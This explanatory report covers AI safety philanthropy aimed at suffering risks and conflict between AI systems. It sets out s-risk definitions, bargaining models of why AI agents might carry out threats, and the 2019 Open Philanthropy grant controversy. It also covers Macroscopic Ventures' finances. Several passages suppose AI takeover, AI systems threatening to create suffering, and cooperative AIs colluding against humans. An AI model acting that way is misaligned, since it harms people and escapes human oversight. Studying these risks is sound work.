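# AI safety donors who prioritize suffering risks and conflict between AI systems

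## Suffering risks, AI conflict and how they differ from extinction

AI safety is the field that works to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, and charitable donors fund a good part of it. Most of the big donors, including the largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), aim to prevent human extinction or the loss of human control to AI systems. A smaller group worries most about futures that contain vast amounts of suffering, and about destructive conflict between powerful AI systems. Its main funder is Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, and much of its thinking comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity in London. Donors in both groups usually accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, but they disagree about which bad futures to focus on preventing.

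An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humans against their will, whether or not humans then die out. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes a 2024 definition by Dalrymple and colleagues that distinguishes the two, saying that advanced AI may threaten the survival of the species or may lead to "our permanent disempowerment". The two risks are still related, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes extinction as the worst possible result of humans losing control.

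A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of vastly more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. The scale depends mostly on the number of beings who can suffer, which could far exceed the number alive today if civilization spreads through space or computers come to run digital minds (software that has experiences). In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an introduction that CLR hosts, DiGiovanni acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer.

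How likely s-risks are depends heavily on how they are defined. A future with thousands of settled planets, each with about as much pain as present-day Earth and a good deal of happiness, would meet a definition that only requires more suffering than has existed so far, yet many people would welcome it. CLR has since adopted a stricter definition, under which the suffering must be significant relative to all the suffering one expects in the future. *‘S-risks’*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, addresses the ambiguity by making two separate judgments. It considers it very likely that the future holds some suffering, potentially far more than Earth has seen, and guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself.

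The bar also determines how s-risks relate to existential risks, which include extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. In a talk published as Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel called s-risks a subclass of existential risks but allowed for an exception. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and the rest full of happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could believe that humanity had fulfilled its potential. On that view, the s-risk would have occurred without an existential catastrophe.

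### Takeover with and without an s-risk

Suppose an AI system takes control of the world and, to predict what alien civilizations might do, simulates evolution in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain. This takeover would involve an s-risk even if every human had already died, because the victims need not be human. If the system instead killed everyone and covered the planet with machinery that feels nothing, there would be a takeover and extinction but no s-risk.

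An s-risk does not require an AI takeover either, since people could keep full control of AI systems and use it badly. One example in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is digital slavery, in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work under terrible conditions. Human owners could run such an economy because it is cheap and they give little thought to the victims, as people do with factory farms.

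These cases matter to donors because most AI safety money goes to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. DiGiovanni argues that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. It would remove some of them, such as the uncontrolled system that runs painful simulations, but it would also give a dependable tool to any cruel person who got hold of an aligned system. On balance, he doubts that alignment work robustly reduces s-risks.

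### Malevolence, accident and conflict

The s-risk literature names three routes by which suffering on this scale could come about.

The first, malevolence, is the most familiar. Some people enjoy cruelty, and some of them gain power. Psychologists have found that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur together. DiGiovanni infers from this that people who want to cause suffering may be unusually manipulative and power-seeking. With advanced technology and a stable regime, such a ruler could cause widespread suffering for a very long time. Training might also produce something similar in an AI system. Clifton describes one mechanism in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by giving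 up some of its own score to lower an opponent's, so many rounds of selection favour spite.

Accidents are cases where nobody intended to cause suffering. Examples include digital slavery, painful simulations, and seeding other planets with wildlife that then lives through hunger, predation and disease. Most goals an AI system could have are indifferent to suffering, so most alignment failures would not make it seek suffering out. A near miss, however, is an accident in which designers almost succeed in teaching a system to care about suffering. Suffering already affects that system's choices, so one error could make it increase suffering instead of reducing it. OpenAI had a harmless version of this error in 2019, when a bug made a language model maximize outputs that people rated poorly, which researchers had meant to train it to avoid.

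CLR's researchers focus on conflict as a route to suffering. An AI system that is indifferent to people has no obvious reason to make anyone suffer, but it could gain one if it wanted a concession from another system acting for people who care deeply about suffering. Its most effective threat would then be to create a great deal of suffering, even if it placed no value on suffering itself. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* gives CLR's main worry as the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI systems. The Center for Reducing Suffering, another s-risk charity, likewise describes warring agents who threaten worst-case outcomes to force the other side to yield.

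Some authors instead classify s-risks by whether anyone intends the suffering. Malevolence and conflict are then both "agential" s-risks. So is the near miss, because the resulting AI system would cause suffering on purpose, even though its designers never meant it to. The other accidents are "incidental" s-risks, while "natural" s-risks involve suffering that arises without any agent, such as that of wild animals on other planets.

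### Why capable agents might carry out threats

A threat causes suffering only if the target refuses to give in and the threatener carries it out. Both sides are then usually worse off than under some deal they could have struck. Clifton examines why very intelligent agents might still fail to reach such a deal, drawing on the study of war, chiefly the work of the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states fight at all. The same question applies to multi-agent conflict, meaning threats, failed bargaining or fighting between AI systems that act for different parties or goals.

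One answer is private information, meaning each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other can only guess. In an example with invented numbers, two AI systems, A and B, dispute a resource worth 100. Each loses 20 by fighting, whoever wins. B is either weak, with a 20 percent chance of winning a fight, or strong, with a 60 percent chance. B knows which it is, but A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is weak.

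For a weak B, fighting is worth 20 minus 20, or 0, so it will accept an offer of 1. For a strong B, fighting is worth 60 minus 20, or 40, so it will accept only an offer above 40. A can offer 41, which either kind of B accepts, and keep 59. Or A can offer 1. There is a four-in-five chance that B is weak and accepts, leaving A with 99, and a one-in-five chance that B is strong and fights, leaving A with 40 minus 20, or 20. A's average from offering 1 is about 83, compared with 59 from offering 41. A therefore maximizes its expected gain by offering 1, and accepts a one-in-five chance of a fight that leaves both sides worse off than an offer of 41 would have.

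A strong B can't avoid this just by announcing its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement, so A has no reason to believe it. B needs proof, but giving it can be dangerous. If B's strength rests on a secret weapon, showing the weapon may let A defeat it. Clifton suggests that AI systems might handle this problem better than states, because they could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and reveal only the facts needed for a bargain.

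Agents may also be unable to commit to peace. If B will soon be much stronger than A, A may attack now, even though both would prefer a treaty in which B promised not to exploit its future strength. A has no reason to trust that promise without some way to make it binding.

Stronger powers of commitment would sometimes help, but they can also lead to another kind of disaster if the parties commit too early. Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), starts from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must now swerve. So each driver wants to do it first. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

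AI systems could do the equivalent by altering their own code or by building successors with fixed instructions. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a CLR plan from April 2026, gives a simple example. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before they can verify, so the demands add up to 120 percent and neither can back down.

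AIs could come into conflict even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve, reasonably, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which splits a surplus to maximize the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Because the two formulas can give different splits, each AI sees the other as a bully when they meet, and their earlier resolutions commit them to war.

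Kokotajlo argues that even a clever agent that foresees this problem has a reason not to wait. Thinking longer would improve its commitments, but it would also give others time to commit first and leave it to adapt to them. Each agent gains by committing early, even though all of them would be better off if they all waited. Kokotajlo does not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he says he is not certain the problem is a big one.

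Commitments can also be conditional. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) models agents that commit to rules such as demanding everything if the other side would provably give in and otherwise accepting no less than half. These rules can still clash. If one AI ends up insisting on 50 percent and the other on 70, bargaining fails and each turns to its fallback, which may be to fight. Researchers have proposed safeguards, including surrogate goals (harmless extra goals that an agent adopts so that threats target them) and safe Pareto improvements (changes in how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off, however the bargaining would have gone).

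It is hard to judge how much of this would apply to very capable AI. Clifton gives reasons to expect trouble early on. Systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors, and an agent that stops to build those safeguards may fall behind its rivals. This argument depends on the order in which abilities arrive, and nobody has good evidence about that. The argument about incompatible commitments is stronger, because better verification does not remove the problem as long as agents must sometimes commit before they know what others have done.

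### Reasons to put s-risks first

The most direct reason is moral. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness. In milder versions, it takes a large amount of happiness to make up for a small amount of agony. Stricter versions, including some forms of negative utilitarianism, hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. A related view, the Asymmetry, applies only to bringing new people into existence. It holds that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who accepts it would consider an empty universe much less bad than one full of misery.

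A donor can reject all of these and still put s-risks first, for several reasons that DiGiovanni gives. Few people work on the problem (fewer than 50 worldwide, 80,000 Hours estimates), so the best opportunities may still be open. Preventing the worst outcomes may require steering only a few features of AI behaviour, which could be easier than solving alignment outright. A donor who is unsure which moral theory is right may favour a goal that nearly all of them endorse, since theories disagree far more about what makes a future good than about whether agony is bad. A donor might also think s-risks are more likely than most people do, though DiGiovanni grants that the worst ones seem much less likely than extinction.

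In another invented example, two grants cost the same. Grant A cuts extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, and Grant B cuts s-risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the donor considers the two outcomes equally bad, A does ten times as much good as B. B does more good only if the donor considers the s-risk outcome more than ten times as bad as extinction.

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would have trouble reaching a ratio of ten. If a flourishing future is worth +1, extinction 0, and an equally bad future −1, then replacing extinction with flourishing gains 1 and replacing the bad future with flourishing gains 2. The ratio is two, so A is still clearly better. A donor with a strict suffering-focused view may put the ratio in the thousands, or refuse to set any limit on it, and then B is better.

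The neglect and likelihood of s-risks both affect how much a grant can reduce them. At equal moral weights, B is the better choice only if it cuts s-risk by more than 0.01 percentage points. If the total s-risk is 5 percent, B must remove more than a five-hundredth of it, which might just be possible in a neglected field, but if the total is 0.1 percent, B must remove more than a tenth. For a donor who thinks s-risks are very rare, neglect alone is therefore not enough reason to choose B. The donor must also either give s-risks a heavy moral weight or find an exceptionally good grant.

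### Worrying about suffering, about conflict, or both

Worry about suffering risks is separable from worry about AI conflict, and a donor may hold either, both or neither. The two are easy to conflate because CLR's main fear is suffering that results from conflict.

Many people have reason to fear conflict between AI systems regardless of s-risks. AI systems that control weapons for rival states could start a war that kills everyone, which is an extinction risk. They could also ruin a market or wreck a treaty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and traces these partly to the same problems of information and commitment that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies. Its abstract presents the dangers without mentioning s-risks. The foundation's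 field, cooperative AI, studies how AI systems can find and keep mutually beneficial agreements with each other and with people, and it appeals to donors with quite different fears. In 2021, CLR argued that more cooperative AI was valuable to everyone who wants to shape the long-run future, and cited two research agendas motivated by other concerns.

Conversely, a donor may fear vast suffering but expect it to come from cruel rulers or careless treatment of digital minds. That donor might fund work on keeping sadists out of power or on the moral standing of software, and have little interest in bargaining theory. A donor who has neither worry and mainly fears that a single AI system will take over may even see a downside in cooperative AI, because systems that are good at keeping agreements with each other could also work together against humans.

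A grant for research on AI bargaining is therefore decent evidence that the donor cares about conflict, but weak evidence that the donor cares about s-risks. The researchers' names don't settle the question either. Jesse Clifton, who wrote CLR's analysis of why AGIs might fight, is also the third-named author of the Cooperative AI Foundation's report. Finding out whether concern about suffering motivated a grant requires reading the funder's stated reasons, and some funders wrote very little about theirs.

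## The 2019 Open Philanthropy grant and the paired writing guidelines

In July 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $1,000,000 to the Effective Altruism Foundation, the charity that CLR grew out of, and published its reasons. The foundation had spent that spring writing guidelines on how to discuss s-risks in public. Nick Beckstead, one of two Open Philanthropy staff who investigated the grant, wrote a matching set for people who work on extinction. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher and former researcher at the foundation's research institute, objected that the arrangement suppressed ideas and asked whether the money had partly bought silence.

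### From poverty and animals to s-risks

The foundation was part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. The foundation began in 2011 as a student group in Switzerland, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022). Its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute, started in July 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. Brian Tomasik, who did much of the institute's early thinking, left Microsoft that October to focus on research. The institute coined the term "s-risks" in 2016.

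Besides researching future suffering, the foundation worked on global poverty, farm animals and wild animal suffering, and it organized effective altruists in German-speaking countries. In 2018 it raised about $5 million from professional poker players for charities it considered effective. It also launched a ballot initiative that led the city of Zurich to raise its development aid from $3 million to $8 million a year.

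In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation still described itself as a Berlin charity with three projects and 11 to 16 full-time staff. A year later, it had settled on s-risks from advanced AI as its focus and was handing most of its community building to other groups (Effective Altruism Foundation, 2018). Its moral concern changed less than its focus, because its stated vision had covered all sentient beings, and someone who gives moral weight to animals has little reason to exclude the far more numerous beings who might exist later.

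By its own account, the foundation collaborated little with groups focused on preventing extinction until 2018, even though both sides worried about AI. One likely reason is that a person who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness may conclude that human extinction would be an improvement, a view that will alarm people working to prevent it. In 2017 the foundation began sharing its research with other longtermists and asking for their comments. In response, it cut back on public moral advocacy and did more research on how to prevent s-risks. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers, some of them from OpenAI and DeepMind.

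The foundation also wanted a broader base of donors. At the end of 2018 it had enough reserves to last 18 months, but very few donors supplied 80 percent of its funding.

### A grant with reservations

Open Philanthropy's grant provided $500,000 a year for two years. The annual amount was more than half of the foundation's 2019 budget of $925,000. The money went to research and general operations.

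The investigators were Beckstead, then the program officer for effective altruism, and Claire Zabel. Neither wrote the public grant page, but both reviewed it, as did the foundation's staff. The page is unusually frank for an announcement that the recipient had reviewed. Open Philanthropy said it shared the value of preventing suffering but had "felt ambivalent" about the foundation's work, though it liked some of the projects without reservation. It considered the work speculative and suffering-focused, and thought the work could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully.

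A major purpose of the grant was therefore to change how the foundation worked. Open Philanthropy wanted to encourage the foundation and other grantees in the area to put more emphasis on aims that people with different values share. It filed the grant under building the effective altruism community, not AI safety. Its stated reasons suggest that it wanted to support a group it had mixed feelings about and push that group in a direction it preferred. This is a more limited aim than making s-risks a priority, which someone who saw only the amount and the recipient might think the largest AI safety funder had done.

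### What each side asked its writers to do

The foundation wrote first. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, date their first version to March 2019 and say that Beckstead wrote his in response. Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges ran the foundation together. Their argument starts from three beliefs that they consider dangerous in combination:

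- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should always maximize expected value by one's own lights, whatever common sense or other people say.
- One should take such conclusions literally and act on them in creative, unconventional ways.

Someone who holds all three beliefs might try to cause human extinction or sabotage efforts to prevent it. The foundation already argued against the second belief, and it did not want to discourage the third in general, because taking ideas seriously is central to effective altruism. It therefore focused on the first and asked writers to do less to promote pessimism about the future.

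Vollmer and colleagues also gave reasons that should appeal to a reader who cares only about suffering. They argued that an attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and could well increase suffering. It would also ruin the reputation of everyone associated with s-risks and shut them out of work on AI alignment. They expected careful writing to build trust, which would bring benefits such as joint retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to large donors.

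Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* for the organizations on the other side. Five of them endorsed it: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy itself. So did the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the researcher Carl Shulman. Beckstead also hoped to reach the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, both at Oxford University, but neither is on the list of endorsers, although Bostrom directed the first. Torges told Knutsson in a message that the Global Priorities Institute had reservations related to its academic position.

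| | Beckstead | Vollmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | Effective altruism organizations that write about longtermism and existential risk | Anyone who writes publicly about s-risks or suffering-focused ethics, including in scholarly work |
| Main request | Acknowledge that the future could go very badly even if humanity survives, for example through AI conflict | Write about practical ways to reduce s-risks, without saying how the future could be bad overall |
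| Opposing views | Flag assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, such as the high value of creating many flourishing generations | Include some of the best counterarguments, going beyond academic norms, and mention how widely effective altruists accept them |
| Sensitive material | Discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms, but only with receptive audiences | Add context to vivid descriptions of suffering; consider sharing risky texts privately |
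| If cooperation conflicts with honesty | Side with the truth | Side with honesty |

Both texts recommend discussing moral uncertainty and compromise between value systems. They also contain a nearly identical passage that bars from the community anyone who advocates or commits serious violence in the name of doing good.

The concessions differed in kind. Beckstead asked his readers to add a topic, and a person who weighs happiness and suffering equally can readily agree that a future full of misery would be terrible. He also told them not to overstate how plausible they found ideas or cite work that did not merit it. The foundation asked its readers to add counterarguments and to withhold a conclusion that some of them believed.

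The foundation had reasons to accept this anyway. Writers worried about extinction had far more readers, so a few pages on s-risks in a popular book could do more than another essay on pessimism. Most of the foundation's own researchers may also have given up little. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most people working to reduce suffering expected, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future would be very positive. Their case for s-risks depended instead on fairly strong moral assumptions, or on how few people worked on the problem. Someone who wanted to defend pessimism itself, as Knutsson did, gave up much more.

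### Knutsson's charge of suppression

Torges sent Knutsson both documents on 18 July 2019. Knutsson was by then a doctoral student at Stockholm University, though the institute's website still listed him. Knutsson (2019) quotes the accompanying message in an essay about effective altruism. Torges called the guidelines a coordinated effort. He accepted that the foundation would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", but thought the public discussion would still improve. The foundation had already commented on important 80,000 Hours articles and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and Beckstead had invited people to the May workshop.

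Knutsson thought this looked like a private deal over which moral ideas people may defend in public. He pointed out that Beckstead's doctoral dissertation argues nearly the opposite of the pessimistic view, holding that the expected value of the future is astronomically great if humanity may survive for a very long time. The foundation's guidelines suggest that writers cite that dissertation, along with works by several people who endorsed Beckstead's text. Knutsson also says someone told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. On 29 July, he asked the institute to remove him from its website.

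Two of Knutsson's examples concern his own paper, *The World Destruction Argument*. Critics of negative utilitarianism, including Ord, object that it would support destroying the world to end suffering. Knutsson's paper raises a similar objection to classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total happiness minus suffering, counting both equally. He argues that this theory would support killing everyone if happier beings could replace them.

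A journal had already accepted the paper when Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges let the matter drop. In September, someone quoted the paper in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Vollmer told Knutsson that he had spoken with that person beforehand and might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. Torges also contacted a philosophy professor who had given a seminar defending the view that extinction could be good overall, but Knutsson does not know what Torges said.

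These episodes show that the foundation's managers tried, or were willing, to influence what people outside the foundation published. They are weaker evidence of successful suppression, because the forum post was published and Torges's question did not change the paper. But if an author dropped an essay after a private conversation, or circulated it only as a private document, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

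Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the whole motive. He argued that Beckstead, Ord and others had promoted moral views that can justify killing for a large enough benefit, so he suspected them of wanting to weaken a rival view. Beckstead's guidelines partly answer this by warning extinction-focused writers that talk of cosmic stakes can encourage extremism on their side too. But only the foundation's guidelines ask writers to play down a belief about the value of the future for that reason.

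Knutsson's most serious claim is that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if the foundation had not written its guidelines. He gathered this from a conversation with a manager at the foundation, whom he does not name or quote. He acknowledges that he does not have conclusive evidence for everything in the essay, and he attributes no malice to the foundation's staff.

### The replies, and how far the documents go

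In an email exchange that he published in part, Knutsson (2019) asked Open Philanthropy whether it had explicitly or implicitly made the grant conditional on the guidelines, and whether Beckstead had influenced their wording. A communications officer replied twice that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add beyond its grant page. Knutsson asked Torges similar questions. Torges first said he could not share more information, and then that the foundation was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Neither organization told Knutsson whether he could publish its replies, so he only summarizes them.

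The foundation responded to the wider criticism in December 2019, when it published both sets of guidelines. It presented them as cooperation in which both sides gave something, and said it had a responsibility to ensure that people who took up s-risks because of its writing also rejected violence. It admitted that it had not sought feedback systematically enough, which left some people in its network unhappy with the result, and that it should have published the full texts sooner. It also said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.

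That remark matters more than Knutsson's reported conversation because it came from the recipient. It is consistent with the grant page, where Open Philanthropy tied its doubts to communication and said it wanted more emphasis on shared aims. It is also consistent with the foundation's earlier hope for access to large donors. Together with Beckstead's double role, this is good evidence that the grant and the guidelines were part of one effort to bring the two camps closer.

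The pairing of the grant with the guidelines is not evidence that the grant came with a condition. Funders often prefer groups that communicate carefully, and the foundation had its own reasons to write the guidelines. A private requirement that staff and grantees avoid defending a philosophical view would be much more serious, but the only evidence for one is Knutsson's second-hand account. Open Philanthropy refused to answer, which leaves the question open, though it could easily have denied the requirement if none existed.

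The wording at the time of the grant is uncertain too. Knutsson read a version in July, when Open Philanthropy made the grant, but the copy he kept dates from 10 September, after he had complained. He thinks the foundation may have softened the language in between. It declined to give him the earlier text.

### Renewal and later funding

The foundation planned to weigh the costs and benefits of the guidelines at the end of 2020, and to drop them if they had worked badly. By then it had moved to London and renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, CLR postponed the evaluation by a few months. In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, it said that it had talked to Open Philanthropy staff and extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022. It also said that it had given the review less attention than it wanted and planned a more thorough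 one that year.

The guidelines therefore outlasted the two-year grant, which should have run out around mid-2021. This is some evidence that the foundation didn't accept them only for that money, although CLR may have hoped for more from Open Philanthropy.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did not mention the guidelines in its reviews of 2022 and 2023, so their status after 2022 is unclear. CLR remained cautious, though. It wrote in the 2022 review that drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful and that much of its research remained unpublished for this reason.

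CLR's annual reviews for 2020 to 2023 show no sign of a second Open Philanthropy grant. At the end of 2022, CLR hoped to get money from a large institutional funder in the first half of 2023. In the 2023 review, Clifton, by then CLR's executive director, reported that uncertain funding had delayed hiring a community manager and that CLR was $770,000 short of its target budget. CLR's *Transparency* (2025) page lists Open Philanthropy among its institutional donors but gives no dates or amounts, so the entry could reflect the 2019 grant alone or a later one as well.

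The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had meanwhile found a larger donor. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures, gave it about $1.24 million in 2021, according to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, which was more than Open Philanthropy had given over two years.

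## Macroscopic Ventures, the main funder

Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit association in Basel. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and took its present name in early 2025. Its initial wealth came from FTT, a token issued by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It invested some of its money in the AI company Anthropic, whose shares have since risen enormously in value.

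### A salary paid in tokens

Ruairi Donnelly was one of the first employees of Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. He became chief of staff at FTX, Bankman-Fried's exchange, when it launched in 2019. FTX let early employees buy its FTT tokens for 5 cents each, a few weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly asked FTX to convert $562,000 of his salary into about 11.2 million FTT and send them to a Swiss charity he had co-founded, the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2023. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarizes the Journal's account.

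At the opening price, the tokens were worth $11.2 million, twenty times the pay Donnelly had given up. The charity made millions by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while he still worked at FTX. According to the news site CryptoPotato, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that most of the charity's wealth came from this transfer. Donnelly later left both companies to concentrate on the charity.

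FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 with about $30 million of the charity's money still on the exchange. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* puts this at a fifth of the charity's $150 million in assets. The article also gives $150 million as the proceeds from selling the tokens at $1, which can't be right, because 11.2 million tokens would have brought in only $11.2 million at that price. In early 2023 Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the frozen account for a fraction of its value. It is unclear whether he found a buyer or how much the charity eventually recovered.

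The bankruptcy also raised the question of who had owned the tokens. In December 2022, the managers of the bankrupt companies said they would arrange for charities and political campaigns to return FTX's donations, and would take legal action against any that refused. The charity's financial statements described the tokens as a grant that FTX had sent at Donnelly's request, which makes them sound like such a donation. But Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, says the tokens were Donnelly's unpaid wages and never belonged to the exchange, according to *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from his law firm, Mintz. He also says that Donnelly did nothing wrong and that nobody has accused him of misconduct.

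Halperin's explanation fits the reported facts, since Donnelly gave up salary to get the tokens. A critic could still object that the charity got them at a price unavailable to the public, then sold them on the public market while its co-founder held a senior job at the company that issued them.

### A fortune that rose and fell

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, has a page on the charity. The page's edit history contains four estimates of the charity's wealth, and CryptoSlate gives a later one.

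| Date | Reported assets |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | About $45 million |
| Late May 2021 | About $350 million |
| September 2021 | About $550 million, mostly illiquid |
| July 2022 | About $200 million |
| February 2023 | About $150 million, including the $30 million frozen at FTX |

Illiquid assets are those an owner can't sell quickly at their stated value. Shares in a private company are one example, and a large holding of FTT would be another, because selling millions of tokens at once would have pushed the price down. Cryptocurrency prices soared in 2021 and slumped in the first half of 2022, so much of the $550 million may have been a paper gain that the charity never had a chance to spend. The collapse of FTX doesn't explain the fall to $200 million, because it came four months after that estimate.

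### Early shares in Anthropic

The charity invested in Anthropic twice. In 2021, Anthropic named it among the investors in its $124 million Series A funding round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led that round, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, also invested. Bankman-Fried led the next round, the Series B. According to Anthropic, the other investors included the charity and two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh.

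The funder made the first of these investments, in Anthropic, partly on the recommendation of staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. The review describes Anthropic as a recently announced startup led by Dario Amodei, formerly of OpenAI, but does not explain why CLR's staff favoured it.

The size of the stake is not public. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. At that valuation, a stake of 0.1 percent would be worth $965 million, almost five times everything the charity owned in July 2022. The Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Jonas Vollmer* quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten, which praised the investment as a practical form of AI forecasting when Anthropic was worth $60 billion.

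Macroscopic's plans also suggest that it has become much richer. In *Macroscopic Ventures*, a profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, the charity says it deploys up to $100 million a year in grants and investments and expects to deploy significantly more in the years ahead. With $150 million in assets, it could have sustained $100 million a year for only eighteen months. The rise in Anthropic's value is the more obvious explanation, though Macroscopic may have found new donors.

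### What Macroscopic pays for

Macroscopic has so far granted much less than $100 million a year. *Macroscopic Ventures*, an April 2026 description on the EA Forum, lists about $30 million in grants for 2025. The grant-search site Granted AI, a weak source, lists about $10 million for 2024. If that is right, giving roughly tripled in a year.

Granted AI also describes the $100 million as the total that Macroscopic plans to give in grants. The charity's own profile, which is the better guide, gives the figure as a yearly ceiling that includes investments. Buying shares in a startup may do good, but it is not a donation, and the charity may get the money back with a profit. The ceiling is therefore not a measure of Macroscopic's annual giving.

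Macroscopic's best-known commitments concern conflict between AI systems. It pledged $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation and gave $3 million for a related laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.

A second concern is that malevolent or fanatical people could use AI to cause a catastrophe. The EA Forum's description mentions two ways to prevent this. Compute governance controls access to the powerful chips that developers need to train AI systems, and information security makes it harder to steal a finished system.

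Grants that clearly serve this aim are harder to find. Granted AI lists the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy as a past recipient, and the institute's fellows study compute governance, among other topics. But controls on chips also appeal to people who mainly fear that AI systems themselves will take over, so the grant is weak evidence of which danger Macroscopic had in mind. The same is true of Macroscopic's support for the Institute for Law and AI, which falls under its broader interest in governance.

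Its work on AI welfare, meaning the interests of AI systems that may be able to suffer, is easier to identify. In May 2024, Macroscopic gave $1 million toward a $6 million endowment for New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program. The Navigation Fund, which also supports AI safety and animal welfare, gave the other $5 million, according to Fogel's (2024) *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy*. The program started in autumn 2022, and the endowment allowed it to become a permanent center. Its researchers study whether animals and AI systems are conscious, and what moral, legal and political status they should have.

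An endowment normally pays out only a small part of its value each year. At a rate of 4 percent, Macroscopic's $1 million would provide $40,000 a year and could do so indefinitely. Granted AI also lists the AI welfare research group Eleos AI and the think tank Rethink Priorities as past recipients.

This research could help prevent digital slavery. If researchers could tell which systems feel pain, governments might pass laws to protect those systems while they were still rare. People could also support the work without holding any view about the distant future, simply because they suspect that a chatbot might soon have feelings and want to find out.

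Macroscopic lists animals last among its causes, and the New York University grant covers them too. The charity's legal purpose is to improve the quality of life of future generations, chiefly by supporting research on how to avoid technological risks, according to OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, which reproduces data from the Swiss commercial register. The charity may also work to protect animals and reduce their suffering, but does not have to.

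### Paying for AI safety with AI shares

Macroscopic funds work on AI law and policy, but its own wealth probably depends on the value of an AI company. Suppose it holds $1 billion in Anthropic shares (an invented figure), and one of its grantees proposes a law that would make large AI models slower and more expensive to build. If the law lowered Anthropic's value by 10 percent, Macroscopic would lose $100 million, as much as it expects to deploy in a year. Even honest staff might find the objections to such a law a little more convincing than they otherwise would. Grantees might also avoid criticizing Anthropic without anyone asking them to.

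One reasonable defence is that the profits belong to a nonprofit, so they pay for grants and do not enrich shareholders. Another is that Anthropic's value should rise if AI advances quickly, which is when a funder worried about AI would most want to spend. That is a good argument for owning AI shares, but a weaker one for buying them in a funding round, where the money goes to the company and helps it build more advanced systems. An investor can reply that others would have put up the money anyway, but it is hard to establish how far that was true in 2021, before ChatGPT drew so many investors to AI.

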